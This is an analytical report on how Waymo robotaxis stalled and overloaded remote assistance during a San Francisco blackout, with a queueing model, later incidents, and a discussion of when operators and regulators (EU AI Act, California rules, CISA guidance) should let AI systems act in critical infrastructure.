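The most detailed records are two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the service's regulators. Waymo (2026) gives the company's account. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's, including records from its fire and emergency departments. The table also draws on the electricity company's timeline, from Smart Cities Dive, and a newspaper account of the mayor's text messages, Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

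| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 1:09 pm | The main outage begins; it peaks about two hours later |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking the road |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
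| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo car blocks its way |
| 5:28 pm | City staff ask Waymo to move that car |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call Waymo about another car, which is blocking a fire crew; they are still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire crew |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends the service; city staff call again about the ambulance |
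| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |
| 8:24 pm | The mayor gets confirmation of the suspension |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Before the fire crew was blocked, the city had sent two messages telling driverless-car companies to avoid the area.

Between about 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Calls to the city's 911 line were up about 40% that day, so the dispatchers had little time to spare.

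San Francisco counted 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. The city believes it missed many other incidents because its staff were busy with the emergency.

Waymo said in its filing that the cars had no notable problems with dark signals in the first hours, and that the overload began at about 5 pm. But a car had blocked firefighters at 2:20 pm, and dispatchers were calling the hotline by about 3 pm. The overload may therefore explain most of the evening's trouble but not these earlier problems. The filing does not explain why requests surged two hours after the outage peaked. Nightfall, evening traffic and a growing backlog could all have contributed.

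Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that experts at first suspected the cars had lost their cellular connection to the remote workers. Waymo said that local connectivity had delayed some confirmations, according to a San Francisco Standard article that Gaslamp reposted. In its later filing, Waymo blamed only the number of requests.

### What the numbers count

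Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the outage area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, about two per car. Some accounts give the number of stops as the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mentions more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, also counts over 1,500 stalled vehicles, though Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the whole city.

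More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Crews had to collect the remaining cars, some of which had parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo told KQED that its own roadside staff or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and that first responders moved two more cars. But city records show that first responders moved cars in at least four incidents.

The figure of 1,593 is only a rough measure of how much the cars blocked traffic. Regulators define these events as stops in which the car can't proceed without help, but Waymo says some were ordinary waits in heavy traffic. However, the count leaves out stops shorter than two minutes, which can also cause long traffic jams when signals are out.

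An evaluator also cannot work out from these numbers how often a dark signal caused a long stop. If all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, there would have been up to 23 for every 100 successful crossings. The real rate was lower, but nobody outside the company knows by how much. The 7,000 crossings all happened during one blackout, so they provide much less evidence than 7,000 independent tests would.

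Waymo declined to give any number of stalled cars at a regulators' conference on 9 January, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports. It released the totals three weeks later. In a reply, the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026) listed what was still missing:

- the number of confirmation requests
- how long the cars waited for an answer
- how many cars were stuck at intersections while they waited
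- the average and longest stop

At a city hearing in March, Waymo said it had about 70 remote workers for a fleet of about 3,000 cars nationwide. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote workers to cars in operation, so the number of workers answering requests that evening remains unknown. In November 2026, the climate campaigner Hatlestad noted in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that Waymo was still redacting the length of stops from its reports to the state.

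### How requests pile up

Because the real figures are secret, an invented example has to show how such an overload develops. Suppose that ten remote workers take two minutes on average to answer a request. Together they can answer five a minute. If requests arrive at random and some take longer to answer than others, a standard result from queueing theory gives

average wait for a free worker = P / (5 − r)

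Here r is the number of requests per minute and P is the chance that all ten workers are busy. The table's calculations use the usual assumption that the time per request follows an exponential distribution.

| Requests per minute | Chance that all workers are busy | Average wait | Average number of cars waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 25 seconds | 1.6 |
| 4.5 | 67% | 1 minute 20 seconds | 6 |
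| 4.75 | 83% | 3 minutes 18 seconds | 16 |
| 6 | Nearly 100% | Keeps growing | 60 after an hour |

If requests rise 19%, from 4 to 4.75 a minute, the average wait becomes eight times as long. Above five a minute, the queue keeps growing. At six a minute, it grows by one car every minute, so after an hour 60 cars are waiting and the next car to join waits 12 minutes for a free worker.

The queue also lasts longer than the surge. If requests fall back to four a minute after that hour, the workers shrink the backlog by only one car a minute and need another hour to clear it. A delay like this could be one reason San Francisco received the most reports after Waymo had suspended its service.

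Stopped cars can also cause more requests. A car waiting in a traffic lane slows the vehicles behind it, and other driverless cars may need help to get through the jam. If each waiting car causes one extra request every 20 minutes, and requests would otherwise arrive at 4.5 a minute, then ten waiting cars add half a request a minute and bring the total to five, the workers' limit. The queue tends to shrink when it is shorter than ten cars and to keep growing when it is longer.

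This feedback loop makes the overload hard to reverse. With 60 cars waiting, the extra requests come to three a minute, so the queue keeps growing even if other requests drop from 4.5 a minute to 4. The queue shrinks only if those other requests fall below two a minute. Retries sustained an overload in a similar way in the hotel-booking application that agents had to repair.

Waymo reported in its filing that waiting cars added to congestion, and that congestion in turn accounted for some of the long stops. It is unknown how strong this effect was. Smith, a law professor, suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor management of the queue could also have made delays spiral. Pictures from that evening showed some robotaxis blocking others, so workers may have needed to free particular cars first. Smith points out that this is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

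### Why tests of a single car would miss this

Suppose the ten workers support 1,000 cars, and each car normally sends one request every 250 minutes, for a total of four a minute. A car surrounded by dark traffic signals sends one every 20 minutes. A small outage that affects ten cars raises the total to only about 4.5 a minute, but a blackout that affects a third of the fleet raises it to about 19, nearly four times what the workers can handle.

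A test of a single car would not reveal this problem. The car would recognize the dark traffic signal, send an occasional request, soon reach a free worker and cross safely. A record of many small outages would not reveal it either, because the fallback fails only when a common cause, such as a blackout, makes many cars need it at once.

To handle the blackout in the example, the company would need at least 39 workers instead of ten, or cars among dark traffic signals would have to send about one seventh as many requests. An evaluator can estimate these numbers by simulating every car in a district requesting help at once and measuring how long cars stay stopped in traffic. The simulation should also cover a loss of communications, because extra workers can't help cars they can't reach.

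The blackout that delayed remote assistance also strained its backups. Dispatchers waited on an overloaded hotline, and Waymo's own facilities had lost power. An evaluator should therefore test these backups together.

If a car can pull over while it waits, a slow answer mainly inconveniences its passenger, but if the car stops in a lane, the wait also delays everyone behind it. According to Smith, if a car pauses in active traffic where a human driver wouldn't, it should arguably count as Level 3 on the industry's scale of automation, not Level 4. A Level 4 system must reach a safe state by itself when it can't continue, while a Level 3 system may rely on a person to take over.

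### Waymo's case and its critics

Waymo argues that its cars correctly handled the vast majority of traffic lights that had lost power. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, testified at the March hearing that the company did not stop the service at once because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. Waymo suspended the service when it became clear that the electricity company's repair estimates were too optimistic. Cooper took responsibility for poor communication with the city and, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, conceded that "we did not perform well".

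Waymo now alerts its staff when requests about dark signals surge, so they can respond sooner than in December, when 55 minutes passed between the start of the surge and the suspension. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. Waymo says it has also improved staffing for major incidents, but at the hearing it would not say how many people it had added.

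Marking a blackout deals directly with the cause of the queue, but it also means that cars cross more dark intersections without a human check. Waymo did not disclose in its filing how often remote workers had told a car to wait, so outsiders can't judge how much the checks improved safety.

Waymo also cited its safety record at the hearing, saying its cars had 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in San Francisco. By November 2026 it was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries across the miles its cars had driven without a human at the wheel, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026). In the Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), experts said such data reflect limited operating conditions. The figures are still relevant to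 whether robotaxis make ordinary traffic safer, but they count only crashes. A car that delays an ambulance by 40 minutes does not affect them, and one bad evening hardly changes an average over many millions of miles.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued that the blackout was foreseeable, telling Axios that "California loses power all the time". Fortune (2025) reports that before the state approved the service, city officials had flagged dozens of cases of robotaxis stopping and blocking traffic. In June 2025, during another emergency, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response.

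City supervisor Myrna Melgar told KQED that Waymo's support system was "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles, wants regulators to demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). An earthquake could block streets and cut communications as well as power.

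The Taxi Workers Alliance wants the state to limit the number of driverless cars until the technology can handle such disasters. Its members compete with Waymo for passengers, but the queue example supports part of its argument. If the number of remote workers stays the same, a larger fleet will send them more requests for help in the same blackout. A limit would be less useful if the company hired more workers or the cars needed less help. The alliance also warns about future models without a steering wheel. Firefighters could not drive these cars out of the way.

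### What happened in 2026

The later incidents reported in San Francisco show that a fleet can get stuck for reasons other than a power cut. None of them was another large blackout, so it's unclear from them whether the software changes would prevent a similar queue.

On 4 July 2026, traffic came to a standstill as crowds left a fireworks show near the Golden Gate Bridge. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars stalled in the jam. Crews had to tow several that ran out of battery. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes cars that used up their charge while idling and then blocked traffic for hours. This is another feedback loop, because a jam drains batteries and dead cars make the jam worse. Better handling of dark signals would not have prevented it. Human drivers were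 stuck too, so Waymo's cars did not cause all of the delay. Mayor Daniel Lurie raised the cars' part in the delay with state officials (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*).

Floods caused further problems. In May, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. It updated the software, but a car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, and Waymo paused its service there that morning. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that cars blocked intersections, apparently because they would not drive through the water. These cars seem to have made the opposite mistake from those in San Antonio and Atlanta, so making cars more cautious about water could lead to more blocked intersections.

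A week earlier, California had barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars repeatedly entered construction zones. CBS News reports in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* that the latest cases came after the company took corrective action for similar ones in May. Each of these mistakes involved only one or a few cars, unlike the December overload, so tests of individual cars are more likely to find them.

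The magazine Fast Company twice examined city records to see how common such problems are. Its first review, described in Futurism's *Beta Tested*, found that calls from San Francisco's transit control centre to Waymo about stalled cars had averaged about 20 minutes since 2024. Long calls were therefore normal even before the blackout.

The second review, in late 2026, drew on hundreds of pages from San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix. According to a GSMinfo summary, San Francisco's bus drivers had recorded more than 100 problems with Waymo cars, and the city's emergency department was logging dozens of incidents a month. These counts do not give a failure rate, because Waymo was by then providing about 500,000 paid rides a week across 15 cities, and staff may not report every incident. The mayor's office has concluded that the cars work well in ordinary conditions but fail in unusual ones,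 and the city now uses virtual boundaries to keep them away from large events.

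## Deciding where such a system may be used

San Francisco lets driverless taxis run on most streets on most days but keeps them away from large events. Decisions about other AI systems usually have to be this specific. An operator chooses which tasks the system may do, under which conditions, and what happens when those conditions end.

### Five questions in order

The operator should first decide what the system may do. An adviser gives information to a person who makes the decision. A screening tool chooses which cases a person or a solver will examine, and an acting system sends commands itself. Nobody reviews the cases a screening tool discards, so the tool has made the decision on those cases, but buyers can easily mistake it for an adviser.

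Next comes the time between an error and the harm it causes. A person can prevent the harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to correct < time until harm

People have hours to review a forecast of tomorrow's demand. The final collapse of Spain's power grid took 84 seconds, so human approval of each command would have offered little protection.

The operator then needs an independent check, one that can be right when the model is wrong. A solver is not independent if it relies on the same faulty meter or outdated grid layout as the model.

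The fallback also has to keep working during the event that makes it necessary. The San Francisco blackout that stalled Waymo's cars also shut down some of the company's facilities.

Finally, people may have to take over many cases at once. The minimum number of staff is

requests per minute at the peak × minutes per request

In the earlier example of a fleet with ten remote workers, a blackout would have required at least 39.

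If the answer to any of the last three questions is no, the operator can give the system less authority or a narrower domain. The operator should base each answer on the worst error rate compatible with the tests. A system that got through 20 breakdowns without failing could still fail in one out of seven.

### The same tool as an adviser and as a controller

Suppose a line has failed on the standard grid with 118 nodes and 186 lines. Any of the other 185 lines could fail next, and five of those failures would start a cascade. A machine-learning tool flags 95% of dangerous cases and 2% of safe ones. A detailed simulation can determine whether a case is dangerous in two minutes on one processor core, and the operator has four cores.

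When used as an adviser, the tool only sets the order of the simulations. It flags about eight cases, roughly half of them false alarms. The computers simulate these in about four minutes and the remaining cases over the next hour and a half. If errors are independent, the tool misses at least one of the five dangerous cases 23% of the time, but the later simulations still find it. Without the tool, if the cases were run in random order, a dangerous case would be simulated after 46 minutes on average.

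As an automatic controller, the tool cuts demand in the district threatened by any failure it flags, without waiting for a simulation. Suppose that after most line failures, none of the 185 possible next failures is dangerous. The chance of at least one false alarm is then

1 − 0.98^185 ≈ 98%

The controller would cut off customers needlessly after almost every line failure. If the tool's errors tend to occur together, needless cuts would be less frequent, but probably still too frequent. To keep them to one line failure in a hundred, the tool would have to flag no more than about one safe case in 18,000, instead of one in 50. To show with 95% confidence that the tool meets this limit, an evaluator would need to test it on about 55,000 independent safe cases without a false alarm.

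| Question | Adviser | Automatic controller |
|---|---|---|
| What may it do? | Set the order of simulations | Disconnect customers |
| How fast does harm follow? | A missed danger matters if that line fails before its simulation | A needless cut does harm at once |
| Is there an independent check? | Yes, a simulation of every case | None before the command |
| Does the fallback survive? | Yes, if the simulator has backup power and current data | Only if ordinary protection works without the tool |
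| Can people take over? | Engineers already make the decision | Only if enough staff can reverse several cuts at once |

Suppose an unfamiliar grid layout lowers the detection rate to 50% and raises the false alarm rate to 20%. The adviser would flag about 39 cases, which would take 19 minutes to simulate, and half of the dangerous cases would have to wait longer. The controller would cut off dozens of districts unnecessarily and leave others unprotected.

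The adviser is acceptable only while the computers simulate every case. If staff save time by skipping the cases it doesn't flag, the adviser becomes a screening tool and nobody finds the dangers it misses. The simulator must also represent the relevant kinds of failure, including overvoltage.

An AI system that needs minutes to produce advice can't stop a cascade of failures that is over in seconds. But engineers can use it beforehand to find dangerous outages, simulate a response to each, and load those responses into ordinary protection equipment. The operator could also let the system take actions that do little harm if they are mistaken, such as starting a reserve generator.

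### Safeguards and how they fail

| Safeguard | How it helps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits enforced outside the model | A separate device blocks commands that would overload equipment | The limit is out of date, or permitted commands cause harm in combination |
| A conventional method run in parallel | A solver recalculates the answer from physical laws | It uses the same wrong data, or is too slow to handle every case |
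| Reduced service | The system covers a smaller area, slows down or keeps larger reserves | It starts too late, or the reduction causes harm |
| Manual operation kept in practice | Staff can do the job without the AI | There are too few of them for many faults at once |
| Drills with communications cut | Staff learn what stops working | A drill on a quiet day misses the strain of a real emergency |

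An external limit works best against a single command that is clearly unsafe. It can't supply a command that the system failed to give, and it protects only the quantity it measures. For example, a limit on line loads would have allowed the emergency cuts in demand that raised voltages in Albustami and Taha's simulation of the Spanish cascade.

A conventional method gives broader protection, but it may disagree with the model. The operator should decide in advance what to do in that case, because staff in an emergency may have no time to find out which one is wrong.

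Reduced service often seems safer than it is. A stopped driverless taxi can't hit anyone, but it can block an ambulance. Cutting electricity demand as a precaution leaves customers without power.

Staff need regular practice at manual operation. In December 2025, security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. They recommend training people to check its outputs against other evidence, such as voltage readings or their own senses. But an operator that buys AI to reduce staff may no longer have enough people to take over.

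Drills are the only safeguard in the table that can show whether the others work together. A useful drill would cut the data link during a simulated surge of faults and measure how long the usual number of staff take to regain control. Running it on a copy of the system avoids a real outage, but the copy may have connections that the real system would lose.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets stricter requirements for AI systems it treats as high-risk, including safety components in the operation of road traffic and critical digital infrastructure, and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. A component now counts as a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them.

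The amendment also postponed the requirements for high-risk infrastructure systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts, apply from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they postponed the requirements because work on technical standards and national authorities was delayed.

Systems already in use before the deadline are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption also covers new units of an existing model. A system remains exempt if the grid around it changes, even if that change makes the system unreliable.

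The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*, an EU information page, gives draft examples of which tools are high-risk. A tool that warns a control room about possible outages is not high-risk if it is one precaution among several and people decide what to do. The adviser in the example above would probably not be high-risk either. A tool that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns is high-risk. The two kinds of tool can be hard to tell apart, since a warning of an outage also supports decisions about grid stability.

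The stated reason for exempting the warning tool is that a false warning does not create an outage. This reasoning leaves out missed warnings, which matter more if staff have stopped looking for dangers themselves. In another example, forecasts of grid imbalances are exempt despite the acknowledged risk that a malfunction could affect grid stability.

According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the draft guidelines also limit this category to operators that their governments have designated as critical entities. The same tool could therefore be high-risk at one company and exempt at another. The European Commission says the examples are not exhaustive and may change.

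*Article 15* of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its environment. Backups and fail-safe plans are among the permitted ways to achieve this. Suppliers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, and developers of systems that keep learning must address feedback loops in which outputs distort later inputs.

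Article 15 of the EU AI Act specifies no test for accuracy or robustness and only directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. A supplier could report accuracy on randomly selected test data, and Article 15 alone would not require a separate figure for storms or cascading failures.

### California's rules for driverless cars

The emergency provisions of California's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) took effect on 1 July 2026. They require companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, whether the officials phone a dedicated line or use the voice link in a car. The remote worker must be able to immobilize the car, move it as directed or let the official move it.

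Officials can also send an *emergency geofencing message*, which tells a company to keep its cars out of an area. The company has two minutes to pass the instruction to its fleet. The law sets no deadline for the cars to leave, and a car that is stuck or has lost its connection may be unable to leave.

During the December blackout, the 31 hotline calls from dispatchers lasted five minutes on average, including time on hold. If such calls arrived at random, three people with no other duties could answer about 98% of them immediately. Meeting the 30-second rule would therefore take few staff, and it could have saved dispatchers a lot of time. But the rule does not cover requests from the cars, which made up the queue that evening. AB 1777 sets no limit on how long a car may wait in traffic for a remote worker.

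California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted broader rules in April 2026. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies to deploy ordinary cars. It must also prepare a safety case and meet standards for remote staff. The DMV can restrict a fleet's size, location or speed, or the weather in which it operates.

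Fifty test cars that each drive 100 miles a day would complete 50,000 miles in ten days. If a large blackout happens once a year on average, the chance of one during those ten days is only about 3%. If no blackout occurs during testing, the safety case could still address one. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the safety case to cover AI safety and operational safety "in accordance with relevant standards and best practices". This wording allows a simulated blackout with a surge of requests as evidence but does not require one. The DMV could still request such a simulation, because it may ask for any further information it considers necessary to assess safety.

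The legislature's wording also limits what the California DMV can demand. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department changed its geofencing rule to match AB 1777 after commenters said the draft went further than the law.

A newer California rule penalizes companies whose robotaxis block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). A 20-minute delay can also be fatal but would not trigger that penalty. Texas will require licences and emergency response plans for driverless fleets (EMS1, 2026, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*).

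### What the security agencies recommend

The joint guidance from CISA and its partners comes closest to covering the five questions, although it is not binding. The agencies advise operators to check first whether an established method would work. If operators do use AI, they should limit how much it can control equipment without a person involved and set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual operation. They should also know the ratio of false alarms to real ones. The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

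The guidance calls for tests on dedicated equipment and then on realistic systems that are not in live use. It leaves the operator to set the thresholds and choose which breakdowns to test. Its worked example, a tool that predicts generator failures, lists only one risk, that staff might replace equipment too early. Missing a failure is the more serious error, as in the EU's outage example.

### Whether to demand proof before deployment

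The December blackout renewed calls for stricter rules. Koopman wants proof that driverless cars can handle an earthquake and additional permits for fleets above a certain size, Cyprus Mail reports. Cummings also supports the permits and wants federal rules that ensure backup remote operations. Everyday driving can't reveal a failure that appears only when many cars need help at once, so there is a strong case for acting on such failures before deployment.

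Others stress what people lose by waiting. When AB 1777 became law, the Office of Assemblymember Phil Ting (2024), its sponsor, called for putting public safety first, "but not at the expense of innovation". In CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*, an industry association points to safer roads and better access to transport. If Waymo's crash figures are right, each year of delay leads to serious injuries that its cars would have prevented. A weather service that waited for proof that AI forecasts work in unprecedented heatwaves would have gone without better forecasts of heat records.

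The alternatives to AI also fail in disasters. Human drivers were stuck in the Fourth of July traffic jam too, and Spain's grid collapsed under conventional controls. A fair comparison therefore subtracts the harm the existing method would do in the same event. It should also include any harm the AI adds for people who don't use it, such as patients waiting for an ambulance.

Statistical proof is impractical because showing a failure rate below 1% would take 299 earthquakes without a failure. Regulators can realistically ask for simulations, drills and evidence of enough staff, which need not delay a service for years. In the example, ten remote workers could get about 200 cars through the blackout with an average wait of less than half a minute. A fleet of 1,000 would need about one worker for every 26 cars instead of one for every 100. The extra workers could be on call, but they would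 have to start within minutes because the queue would initially grow by about 14 cars a minute.

CBS News reports that state senator Dave Cortese has introduced a bill that would limit how many cars one remote worker can monitor. The limit would have to reflect the number of requests in a blackout, because one based on ordinary demand would not be enough.

So far, California has mostly let services grow and restricted them when problems appeared. In August 2026, eight months after the blackout, the state's utilities regulator approved a large expansion of Waymo's service (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). In November the state ordered the company's cars off freeways (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*). This approach can work for mistakes that one car makes at a time,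 because regulators may see a pattern before many people are hurt. It is much less suitable for a failure that stops hundreds of cars at once, because regulators may first learn of the problem during an earthquake.
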